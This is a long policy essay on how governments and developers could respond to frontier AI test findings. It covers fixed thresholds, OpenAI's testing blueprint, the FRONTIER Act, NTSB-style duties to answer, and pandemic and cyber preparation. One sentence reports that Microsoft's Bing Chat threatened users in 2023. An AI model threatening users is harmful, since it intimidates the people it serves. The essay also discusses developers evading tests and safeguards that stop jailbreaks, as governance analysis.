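In 2024, when Britain's new Labour government was preparing an AI bill, a group from industry, universities and civil society advised it to keep technical details such as thresholds out of primary legislation. They thought AI was changing too fast for such details to be fixed in statute, and that expert bodies should set and revise them instead. Their advice appears in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

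A fixed threshold can delay a model's release for very little benefit. In the invented case, 30 novices out of 100 succeed with the model, and its uplift exceeds the 15-point threshold. Suppose that a year later anyone can download a free model with which 28 out of 100 succeed. The rule would still delay a new model with which 30 succeed, even though releasing it would add only two successes per hundred to what people could already do.

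A legislature could avoid this by requiring a response and letting an agency update the number, but updates can be slow. American agencies must consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on an OpenAI proposal of the same name. She values this process because it makes it harder for companies to capture the agency. But she also notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

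Judgments that no rule is needed can go out of date too. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's group wrote that frontier models posed limited cyber and biological risks and did not justify a restrictive approach. Nineteen months later, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public. A bill can take longer than that to pass, so a government that waits for clear evidence before creating any power to act may not have one when the evidence comes.

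A harder problem is that a country can restrict only the developers within its reach. Suppose the United States delays the hypothetical model for 60 days, but a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model after 20. The delay then protects people for 20 days instead of 60. It may also send the American company's customers to its competitor, which is why the senators worried that Chinese models would look cheaper and more predictable.

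A warning remains more useful in this situation, because a health agency or software company can act on it no matter who built the model. The argument's strength depends on how far behind the foreign developers are. If they lag by a year, the American rule provides the full 60 days. Even 20 days might be enough to patch a widely used program, although it would be little help to a country that needed a new vaccine.

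### Scientists and enforcers

The Tony Blair Institute's group also wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent body in law, but not a regulator. They compared it with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, whose technical work people trust partly because the laboratory does not punish anyone. They thought companies would cooperate less with AISI if it could penalise them.

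This argument supports giving enforcement to another body, which is compatible with a binding response. The group mentions Britain's National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner. It also accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. The Commons committee's later plan divides the work similarly, though this may not reassure a developer much if AISI's report can still lead the regulator to stop the developer's launch.

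A tester with no power to punish companies can still lose access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, so this was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model. AISI could not have delayed any of these launches. The White House had reportedly asked for American tests to come first on the later models, so the British testers seem to have lost access because of international politics, not because companies feared their findings.

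### How the cost of a finding affects testing

The incentive argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a voluntary test has a 30% chance of revealing a serious jailbreak. Taking part costs the developer $1 million in staff time, and learning of the jailbreak before criminals do is worth $10 million to it. If a finding only informs, the developer's expected gain is

0.3 × 10 − 1 = $2 million

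and it should take part. If the same finding also delays the launch, at a cost of $100 million, the calculation becomes

0.3 × (10 − 100) − 1 = −$28 million

and it should decline. It need not refuse openly. It could hand the model over late, restrict what the testers see, or keep its best engineers too busy to answer questions. It could also search less hard for jailbreaks itself, because a flaw that nobody has found cannot delay anything.

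A finding that only informs still burdens the developer somewhat, because it puts the developer on notice and may embarrass it. A binding finding burdens the developer more, which gives it a stronger incentive to avoid tests.

The record of voluntary testing fits this argument only loosely. The five developers that had signed up with CAISI by May 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) were not risking a veto, and neither was Meta. Yet Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April without an agreement, and in June officials were pressing it by email to sign one, according to a New York Times story summarised by Reuters. A Meta spokesperson said the company expected to reach an agreement (Quartz, 2026). Meta attended the White House meeting on the testing framework in August (Fortune, 2026). It also signed the September accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI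 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the accord does not require government tests.

Meta had stayed out of a scheme that could not block its models, so it must have had a reason other than fear of a blocked release, perhaps just slow negotiations. OpenAI's behaviour also casts some doubt on the argument. After the export controls of June, any developer could see that alarming news about a model might prevent its launch. OpenAI still submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News. This is one case, and OpenAI may have thought that refusing would be riskier. Nobody has yet run a voluntary scheme in which a bad result automatically stops a release, so the two approaches cannot be compared directly.

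Aviation is a better test, because pilots have reported safety problems both to an enforcer and to an agency with no power over them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

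NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA also waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

This history strongly supports separating those who receive safety reports from those who impose penalties. But the protection covers only the pilot, so if a report reveals a cracked part, the FAA can still order repairs or ground every plane of that type. A similar rule for AI might spare a developer any fine for a jailbreak it reported promptly, but still require it to fix the jailbreak before release. The comparison is weaker on anonymity, because NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, whereas testers could hardly disguise which of half a dozen companies had built a leading model.

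Supporters of binding rules have a simpler reply: make the tests compulsory. The developer then cannot decline, and the second calculation above no longer matters. Compulsory testing can even make a developer search harder for flaws. Suppose it suspects a flaw that it could find and fix early for $20 million, while a discovery by the official testers would cost it $100 million in delay. Looking only at these costs, it should fix the flaw early if the testers have more than a 20% chance of finding it. If their chance is only 10%, ignoring the flaw is cheaper. Whether a strict rule encourages companies to look for problems or to ignore them therefore depends on how capable the testers are.

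A law can require a developer to hand over a model, even a version without safeguards, but it is much harder to require engineers to volunteer what worries them, such as an odd training result that an outsider would not know to ask about. A rule that applies only before public release also misses models that a company keeps for its own use.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On the day of Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published a plan that would make testing compulsory but leave companies free to release their models. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the process would work as follows:

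1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, faster hiring, classified computing and help from the security agencies.
2. Once CAISI has enough capacity, developers must submit the most capable models to it before public release. Thresholds determine when a later version needs a new test.
3. CAISI tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the risk from the deployed system and recommends mitigations. It cannot approve or block the release.
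4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and must publish the findings and how it responded to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law because it lacks staff, hardware or time, the developer may release the model without penalty.

In the invented case, CAISI would report the uplift and the jailbreak and recommend a fix. The developer could still launch in three weeks without fixing the jailbreak, as long as it disclosed the findings and its response.

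OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and not "a single institutional gatekeeper", and that a new agency should take on duties gradually. It also wants to protect its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from each one. These reasons are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards. Once testers had found something, the company would still make the most important decision. In July, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help shift safety policy towards preventing harm. Under the blueprint, that would happen only if developers took CAISI's advice.

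The plan does put some pressure on developers through yearly independent audits, penalties for breaking the reporting rules, and liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption. Federal agencies would also stop using models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, though a bad result would not automatically bar a model from federal use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan greatly exceeded his expectations, but he warned that the details of implementation would matter a lot.

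Compulsory disclosure would be a big change from current American practice. The administration has declined to produce key documents even about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Customers, investors and legislators cannot act on reports that only officials and the developer can read, so the case for evaluations that merely inform is much weaker when the results are secret.

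Khan's commentary is the most careful criticism of the blueprint. She argues that compulsory testing without a veto amounts to a well-funded government red team plus a duty to disclose. She thinks this is workable for most of the framework, because disclosure and the threat of lawsuits give companies reasons to behave. But she calls the lack of a veto the weakest point in the design for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit after a pandemic cannot undo the harm.

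She worries more about the deadline, which CAISI would be most likely to miss when many companies submitted models at once. If CAISI can test two models a month and five arrive in the same month, three could be released untested. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might even choose to submit in a busy month. OpenAI also does not specify whether the deadline would be paused if the developer was slow to give access.

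Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, one extra month would let CAISI test two more of the five models, if no others arrived. She notes that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and expects the main constraints to be shortages of experts, who can earn more in industry, and of classified computing facilities.

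She also credits the design with not placing a single government censor between a company and its release, which she calls a legitimate liberal value. That protection depends on the deadline. Without one, an official who disliked a company could block its model by never finishing the tests, which would give the agency a veto in practice that it formally lacks. A fixed extension would keep most of the protection and leave fewer models untested.

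Two of Khan's other concerns would remain even if CAISI met every deadline. The first is that companies could influence what counts as dangerous, because CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it tests and rely partly on their measurements. She suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the agency. The second is that OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that at once, but reliable federal tests might take years to build. If the override came first, California's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks could stop applying to the developer in the invented case before CAISI was ready to test its model.

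## The case for a duty to answer and to prepare

OpenAI's blueprint would require a developer to publish the test findings and its response to them, but it would not require the government to do anything, so officials could read an alarming report and take no action. An intermediate position would add two duties for the government, without requiring anyone to stop the release. An official with the power to act would have to give a reasoned answer to each finding by a deadline, and an agency would have to start limiting the damage that a misused model could do.

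This suits people who think the tests deserve attention but don't trust them to decide a launch. It also makes mistakes cheaper. In the earlier example of a voluntary test, a finding that delayed the launch cost the developer $100 million, which was a good reason to decline testing. If a finding only obliged the developer to write a serious reply, at a cost of perhaps $2 million, its expected gain from the test would be

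0.3 × (10 − 2) − 1 = $1.4 million

and it should still take part.

### Two boards that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, according to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. But under section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code (GovInfo), the Secretary of Transportation "shall give to the Board a formal written response" to each recommendation within 90 days.

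The Secretary can agree to adopt all or part of the recommendation, or refuse. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the Secretary has to propose a timetable when agreeing and give reasons when refusing. The board makes both the recommendation and the reply public. The Secretary also has to report every year on the board's highest priorities. Under the section in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the board tells Congress if that report doesn't arrive, and otherwise has 90 days to send comments on it.

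An answer has to explain what the recipient has done or will do, and by when. The NTSB lists a recommendation as "Open—Await Response" until it receives such an answer, and an acknowledgement alone does not count. It asks for replies to urgent recommendations within 30 days.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer match for AI testing, because much of what it oversees is secret and the official it advises wants to keep the work on schedule. Congress created it in 1988 to review safety at the sites where the Energy Department builds and maintains nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the board publishes its recommendations without the classified details, and the Secretary of Energy has 45 days to accept or reject each one, in whole or in part. The board can extend that deadline by up to 45 days.

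If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must send it to Congress with reasons. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to write an implementation plan and normally a year to carry it out. If the board thinks a threat is imminent or severe, the president makes the decision and must explain it to Congress.

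If the Secretary missed the deadline, a court could probably order a reply, but it could not order the Secretary to agree. In the Utah wilderness case, the Supreme Court limited such orders to discrete actions that the law requires, and a written answer by a fixed date is that kind of action.

The NTSB has long put its acceptance rate at around 80%, counting companies and states as well as the Secretary, and energy secretaries have accepted most of the nuclear board's 60 or so recommendations, at least in part. In *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012), the U.S. Department of Transportation, which has to answer the NTSB's recommendations, even publicized 2010 as its best year in at least five for completing them. But these figures don't measure what the duty to answer achieves, because a board may ask for what it expects to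 get, and some recipients would have acted after a crash anyway.

Some recommendations have taken decades to carry out. The NTSB began recommending automatic braking for trains after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress did not require it until October 2008, a month after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. According to a statutory note on GovInfo, Congress also passed a law in 2002 telling the Secretary and the pipeline safety office to "fully comply" with section 1135, which requires replies to NTSB recommendations. This suggests that they had not been doing so.

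When legislators wanted to act after the deaths at Chatsworth, they had decades of advice on the public record, but that record had not led them to act earlier. This is a serious weakness for AI, because an evaluation body wants a response before the first disaster and has only a laboratory trial to show people.

A statute can at least rule out the emptiest answers. In the invented case, "we take safety seriously and are reviewing the report" should fail, while "we will launch on schedule with the jailbreak open, because closing it would block legitimate vaccine research" should pass, even though it may alarm people. The developer's lawyers would much prefer the first, since the second could become evidence in a negligence suit, so somebody other than the developer has to judge whether the reply is good enough. Ninety days is far too long when the release is three weeks away.

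### What the FRONTIER Act would make compulsory

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which deals with both problems. The bill would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, called independent verification organizations. A developer would have to hire one if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

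The verifier would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would judge whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. This judgment would be difficult, because the verifier would have to estimate the number of likely attackers as well as what the model can do.

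At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it was doing about each recommended fix, and the verifier would have seven days after that to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. A developer that did not answer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving a recommended fix undone. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, but its own response would go only to the verifier and the Under Secretary.

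If a verifier decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it "shall refer the matter to the Secretary" of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then "may issue an emergency order" suspending or restricting the model, including its use inside the company, but is not required to. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the referral as mandatory and the Secretary as authorised to issue the order.

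The bill does not require the Secretary of Commerce to reply to a referral. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days but no notice when the Secretary decides not to issue one, and the Secretary's twice-yearly reports would list orders but not referrals. Some state attorneys general might know about a referral, because they can sign up to receive them. The Secretary of Transportation has to explain in writing a refusal to act on advice about train brakes, but the Secretary of Commerce could ignore a warning of mass death without explaining why. A short amendment would fix this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce either to issue an order within a few days or to give Congress written reasons for not doing so.

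The table shows when the deadlines would fall in the invented case if the developer were large enough to need a verifier. The verifier learns of the uplift and the jailbreak on day 0, three weeks before launch, and decides at once that its last favourable report no longer holds. Each day shown is the latest the bill allows.

| Day | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The verifier has referred the matter to the Secretary, if it thinks the risk is imminent |
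| 7 | The verifier has sent a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer has told the verifier what it will do |
| 21 | The verifier has given its opinion on the reply; the model launches |
| 28 | The Under Secretary has received the reply and the opinion |

Officials would hear of the problem two weeks before the launch but might not see the developer's answer until a week after it. The verifier might not refer the matter at all, because the bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and nobody knows of an actual attacker. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

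As in Anthropic's plan, companies would hire their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill partly counters this through licensing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not making it. A cautious verifier would therefore write down every doubt it had about a model.

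An emergency order would be a severe measure. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem if there was time, and then a final one for 90 days, renewable on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could mean up to ten years in prison. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June 2026 action against Anthropic's models under another law, though officials could still cite a different reason. It would also mean that if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk.

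In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving technical standards to the verifiers, which can revise them faster than Congress can. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises more concern about who would run the system. The bill creates the Under Secretary in a line of its definitions and provides no general budget for the office, which would have 180 days to write most of the rules.

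### The earlier draft and the bill's prospects

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft covered far more than frontier models. It would have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years to evaluate models and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It also provided for private verifiers, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

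The FRONTIER Act keeps the verifiers and the incident reports but does not mention CAISI. Its emergency order seems to be new, since the draft's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, does not list "imminent catastrophic risk" among the key terms. The limit on state laws no longer expires after three years.

The whistleblower protections are also gone. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could still report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary but would have no protection from being fired for doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar complaint. The omission matters for a duty to answer because a company's engineer may be the only person able to say that its answer is false.

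The sponsors split the rest of the draft into separate bills, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released its text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

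Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill, would make less use of test results. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown only after an incident outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The finding in the invented case comes from a structured test, so it would not allow the department to issue such an order.

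### Preparation when no one can stop the model

A government can also respond to a finding by making an attack harder to carry out or less harmful. This lowers u (the added chance of success) or h (the harm from a success) in the earlier risk formula, whichever model an attacker uses.

Suppose again that 50 people want to make the pathogen, and that a foreign company has published the weights of a model with an uplift of 0.2. As with the stolen weights, the model adds 10 expected successes. Blocking a similar American model would barely change this, because attackers could use the foreign one. But if DNA suppliers caught four out of five of the orders the attackers needed, the uplift would fall to 0.04 and the expected successes to 2. This result depends on rejected customers being unable to buy elsewhere, so one careless supplier could undo the reduction.

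For software, preparation mostly means finding and fixing flaws before attackers can exploit them. If testers learn that a model can break into a common program, defenders with early access to the model can use it to find the program's flaws, report them, and get the developers to write a patch. The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 is meant to coordinate this work. A duty to prepare could require testers to send the clearinghouse their relevant findings within, say, three days, and require the clearinghouse to report which flaws remain unfixed.

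The US government already places a similar duty to respond on its own agencies. In 2021 CISA started a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were known to be using, and required civilian federal agencies to fix newly discovered ones within two weeks by default. CISA lists a flaw only when there is evidence of real attacks, whereas a model evaluation could justify a deadline before any attack happens.

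Defence can still arrive too late. A rough measure of the gap is

days of exposure = days needed to prepare − days of warning

If patching takes 30 days and the finding comes 21 days before release, people are exposed for nine days after release. Starting sooner, or delaying the launch by nine days, would close the gap, so someone who favours preparation has good reason to support short delays for cyber risks.

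The 30 days have to include the time people take to install the patch, which is often the slowest part. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts that May. The health service's cyber security staff had told hospitals to install the fix, but Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. The warning was correct and early, and many recipients still did not act on it, which is a case for making preparation a duty and making someone responsible for checking that it is done.

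Defences against biological threats take much longer. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, a record time of nearly eleven months. If a new vaccine takes 300 days, 21 days of warning leave 279 days of exposure, and a further 60-day delay reduces that only to 219. Early access to a model may help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test it on people and manufacture it, and doctors have to vaccinate people in person.

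Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the part of biological defence that most resembles patching software. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that suppliers' screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But screening doesn't stop an attacker who can make the DNA at home, and it helps only where suppliers use it. The United States has relied mainly on guidance and conditions on research funding to encourage its use.

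American law offers a partial precedent for linking AI evaluation findings to medicines. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents pose a "material threat" to the country. The health secretary must then decide which countermeasures, such as vaccines or antidotes, are needed, but the government does not have to buy them. AI findings could fit into this process if the law required Homeland Security to reconsider an agent whenever testers found that a model made that agent much easier to produce. The process would work less well for a model that helps with pathogens in general, because no stockpile covers all of them.

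Taxpayers would pay for most of this, which may seem unfair when a company's product creates the danger. Congress could charge the largest developers a fee, as the FRONTIER Act already does to cover the cost of registering them. A government might also use its preparations as an excuse to allow the release of a dangerous model. That excuse is weak for biological risks because defences take a long time to develop, and a finding three weeks before launch comes too late to start on a vaccine. At that point governments could only speed up work already under way, so they would have to begin their biological defences before any test shows that they need them.

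## Promises to act if the evidence warrants it

Few governments prepare that early. More often they promise to take further measures if the evidence warrants them. Suppose a British minister has already made that promise when UK AISI reports the uplift and the jailbreak in the invented case. The minister could order a fix, commission another trial or do nothing without breaking the promise, because the minister can always say that the evidence does not yet warrant further measures.

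The minister's promise makes action depend on future evidence but, unlike an if-then commitment, doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough or what the action would be, so nobody can show that the minister broke it.

### Six questions for any clause

A reader can find out how much a clause commits anyone to by asking:

1. What finding would set off the action?
2. Who judges whether there is such a finding?
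3. Above what threshold does it count?
4. Who then has to act?
5. What do they have to do?
6. By when?

In the invented case, a clause would pass if it said that when AISI finds an uplift above 15 percentage points on a listed task, the technology secretary must publish within 14 days either a request for specific fixes or the reasons for not making one. People could then see whether the promise had been broken, but the clause wouldn't punish anyone for breaking it. Nobody punished the companies that missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks either. A clause can also answer all six questions and still have a badly chosen threshold.

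Executive Order 14409 directs officials to assess the cyber capabilities of models, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". OpenAI's blueprint calls for institutions that can tell policymakers "whether changing risk profiles warrant additional domestic safeguards" or other precautions. The 2025 US *AI Action Plan* calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". To that end, it recommends that CAISI test models with their developers and that agencies recruit experts, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

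At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Three months earlier, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, Britain's Conservative government had predicted that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured".

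| Clause | Finding | Judge | Threshold | Who acts | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Advanced cyber capability | The NSA's director | Yes, but secret | Officials who run the benchmark | Share assessments "as appropriate" | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | "Changing risk profiles" | Policymakers, with CAISI's advice | None | The government | Safeguards, diplomacy or other precautions | None |
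| Action Plan (2025) | National security risks | CAISI, with developers | None | Nobody named | None named | None |
| Seoul statement (2024) | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight | Not stated | Still to be identified | The signatories | Consider proposals | The French summit, February 2025 |
| British response (2024) | "Matured" understanding of risk | Not stated | None | Legislators, by implication | Legislate | None |

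None of the five passes. The executive order does best on the first three questions because it carefully sets out who measures what, but it is vague about what happens next. The British response names a substantial action, legislation, but gives no way to tell when it is due.

Only the Seoul statement sets a date, so it was clear that the ministers had missed their aim when the French summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. They had not exactly broken a promise, since they had "planned" to collaborate and called the result an "ambition". The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the agreement sound firmer by saying that 27 nations "commit to work together".

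Treating all five as failed promises would be unfair. OpenAI cannot bind Congress, and other parts of its blueprint contain definite duties on testing and disclosure. But this passage does not propose which findings should lead to which safeguards, though OpenAI was free to do so.

The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, expects the evaluations in the US plan to bring no new requirements at first, because CAISI has no power to issue regulations. The results might later prompt an existing regulator to act, but developers cannot tell from the plan which one, if any.

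The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the NSA's assessments under Executive Order 14409, because these centres don't depend on developers' money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access. These changes would improve the order on the second and third questions but not on the last three, so the government could assess a dangerous model very well and still have no plan for acting on the results.

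### Who has to prove what

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest case against waiting for evidence. They consider evidence indispensable but object to demanding a lot of it before passing any regulation. As an example of this demand, they cite Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

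A demand like Casado's puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. In the invented trial, with 100 novices in each group, the measured uplift of 20 points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 9 and 31. That range includes the 15-point threshold, so officials can't prove that the uplift exceeds it, and the developer can't prove that it doesn't. The developer could therefore release the model if officials had the burden of proof, but not if the developer had it.

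Anthropic accepted the second kind of burden when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic was not the only developer to do so in 2025.

Casper and colleagues think the burden is especially unfair because companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also often advise companies not to write about dangers in their products, since a memo can become evidence in court.

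Even honest evidence can mislead people about events that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions when it exploded in 1986, and that record had helped engineers discount warnings.

The argument then becomes circular. Officials lack evidence because nobody has to disclose it, and they decline to require disclosure because they lack evidence. Casper and colleagues avoid this circularity by separating substantive rules, which limit what a company can do with its systems, from process rules, which limit how the company goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner.

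They propose 15 process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in force in the EU. Britain and the United States had one each, a government AI institute. California has since enacted several of the others in SB 53.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and saccharin

Casper and colleagues draw historical support from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, they argue, industry paid for biased science and then said there was too little evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the subject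 of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill.

But these parallels all come from cases where the danger turned out to be real, and some warnings have been false alarms. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on food containing saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats did not apply to humans, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. Someone who defended saccharin in 1977 by asking for better evidence would have been right, despite sounding much like the tobacco industry.

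The evidence also differs, because by 1965 doctors had linked smoking to large numbers of deaths, while nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with a chatbot's help. Several AI companies also publicise the danger of their products, which tobacco companies denied. The parallels do show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic. To show that it is one in a particular case, a critic would need more, such as proof that a company is withholding the evidence it says is missing.

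Casper and colleagues also underestimate what process rules cost. They call the downside of registering too many companies "practically negligible", which is plausible for a registration form but less plausible for incident reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost.

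Process rules also don't by themselves make a promise to act "if the evidence warrants it" any firmer. If developers had to register every model and report every risk, officials would know far more, but the promise would still not specify what they had to do with that knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave that to policymakers whom the new evidence might persuade. This helps to answer the complaint that process rules lead inevitably to harsher ones, but it also means that a government could adopt all 15 measures and go on collecting evidence indefinitely.

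### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, so people may favour waiting for reasons other than protecting an industry. But a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also said that a sudden leap in capabilities might make it impossible to reduce the risk afterwards.

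A little arithmetic helps to show when waiting makes sense. Suppose that a year of research will settle whether a danger is real, and that a rule adopted today would prevent the harm if it is. Waiting for the year is then better if

(1 − p) × W > p × D

where p is the probability that the danger is real, W is the money wasted on a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and D is the harm that would happen during the wait. Let W be $200 million and D be $1 billion. If p is 10%, waiting saves an expected $180 million and costs an expected $100 million, so the government should wait. If p is 20%, the figures are $160 million and $200 million, and it should act.

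The result depends on the research settling the question. If a government that puts p at 10% learns nothing in the first year and waits for a second, the expected harm reaches $200 million, more than the $180 million it had hoped to save. A promise to wait for evidence is therefore worth little unless somebody is required to gather it. The case for waiting also weakens if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because D then includes all the later harm from the copies.

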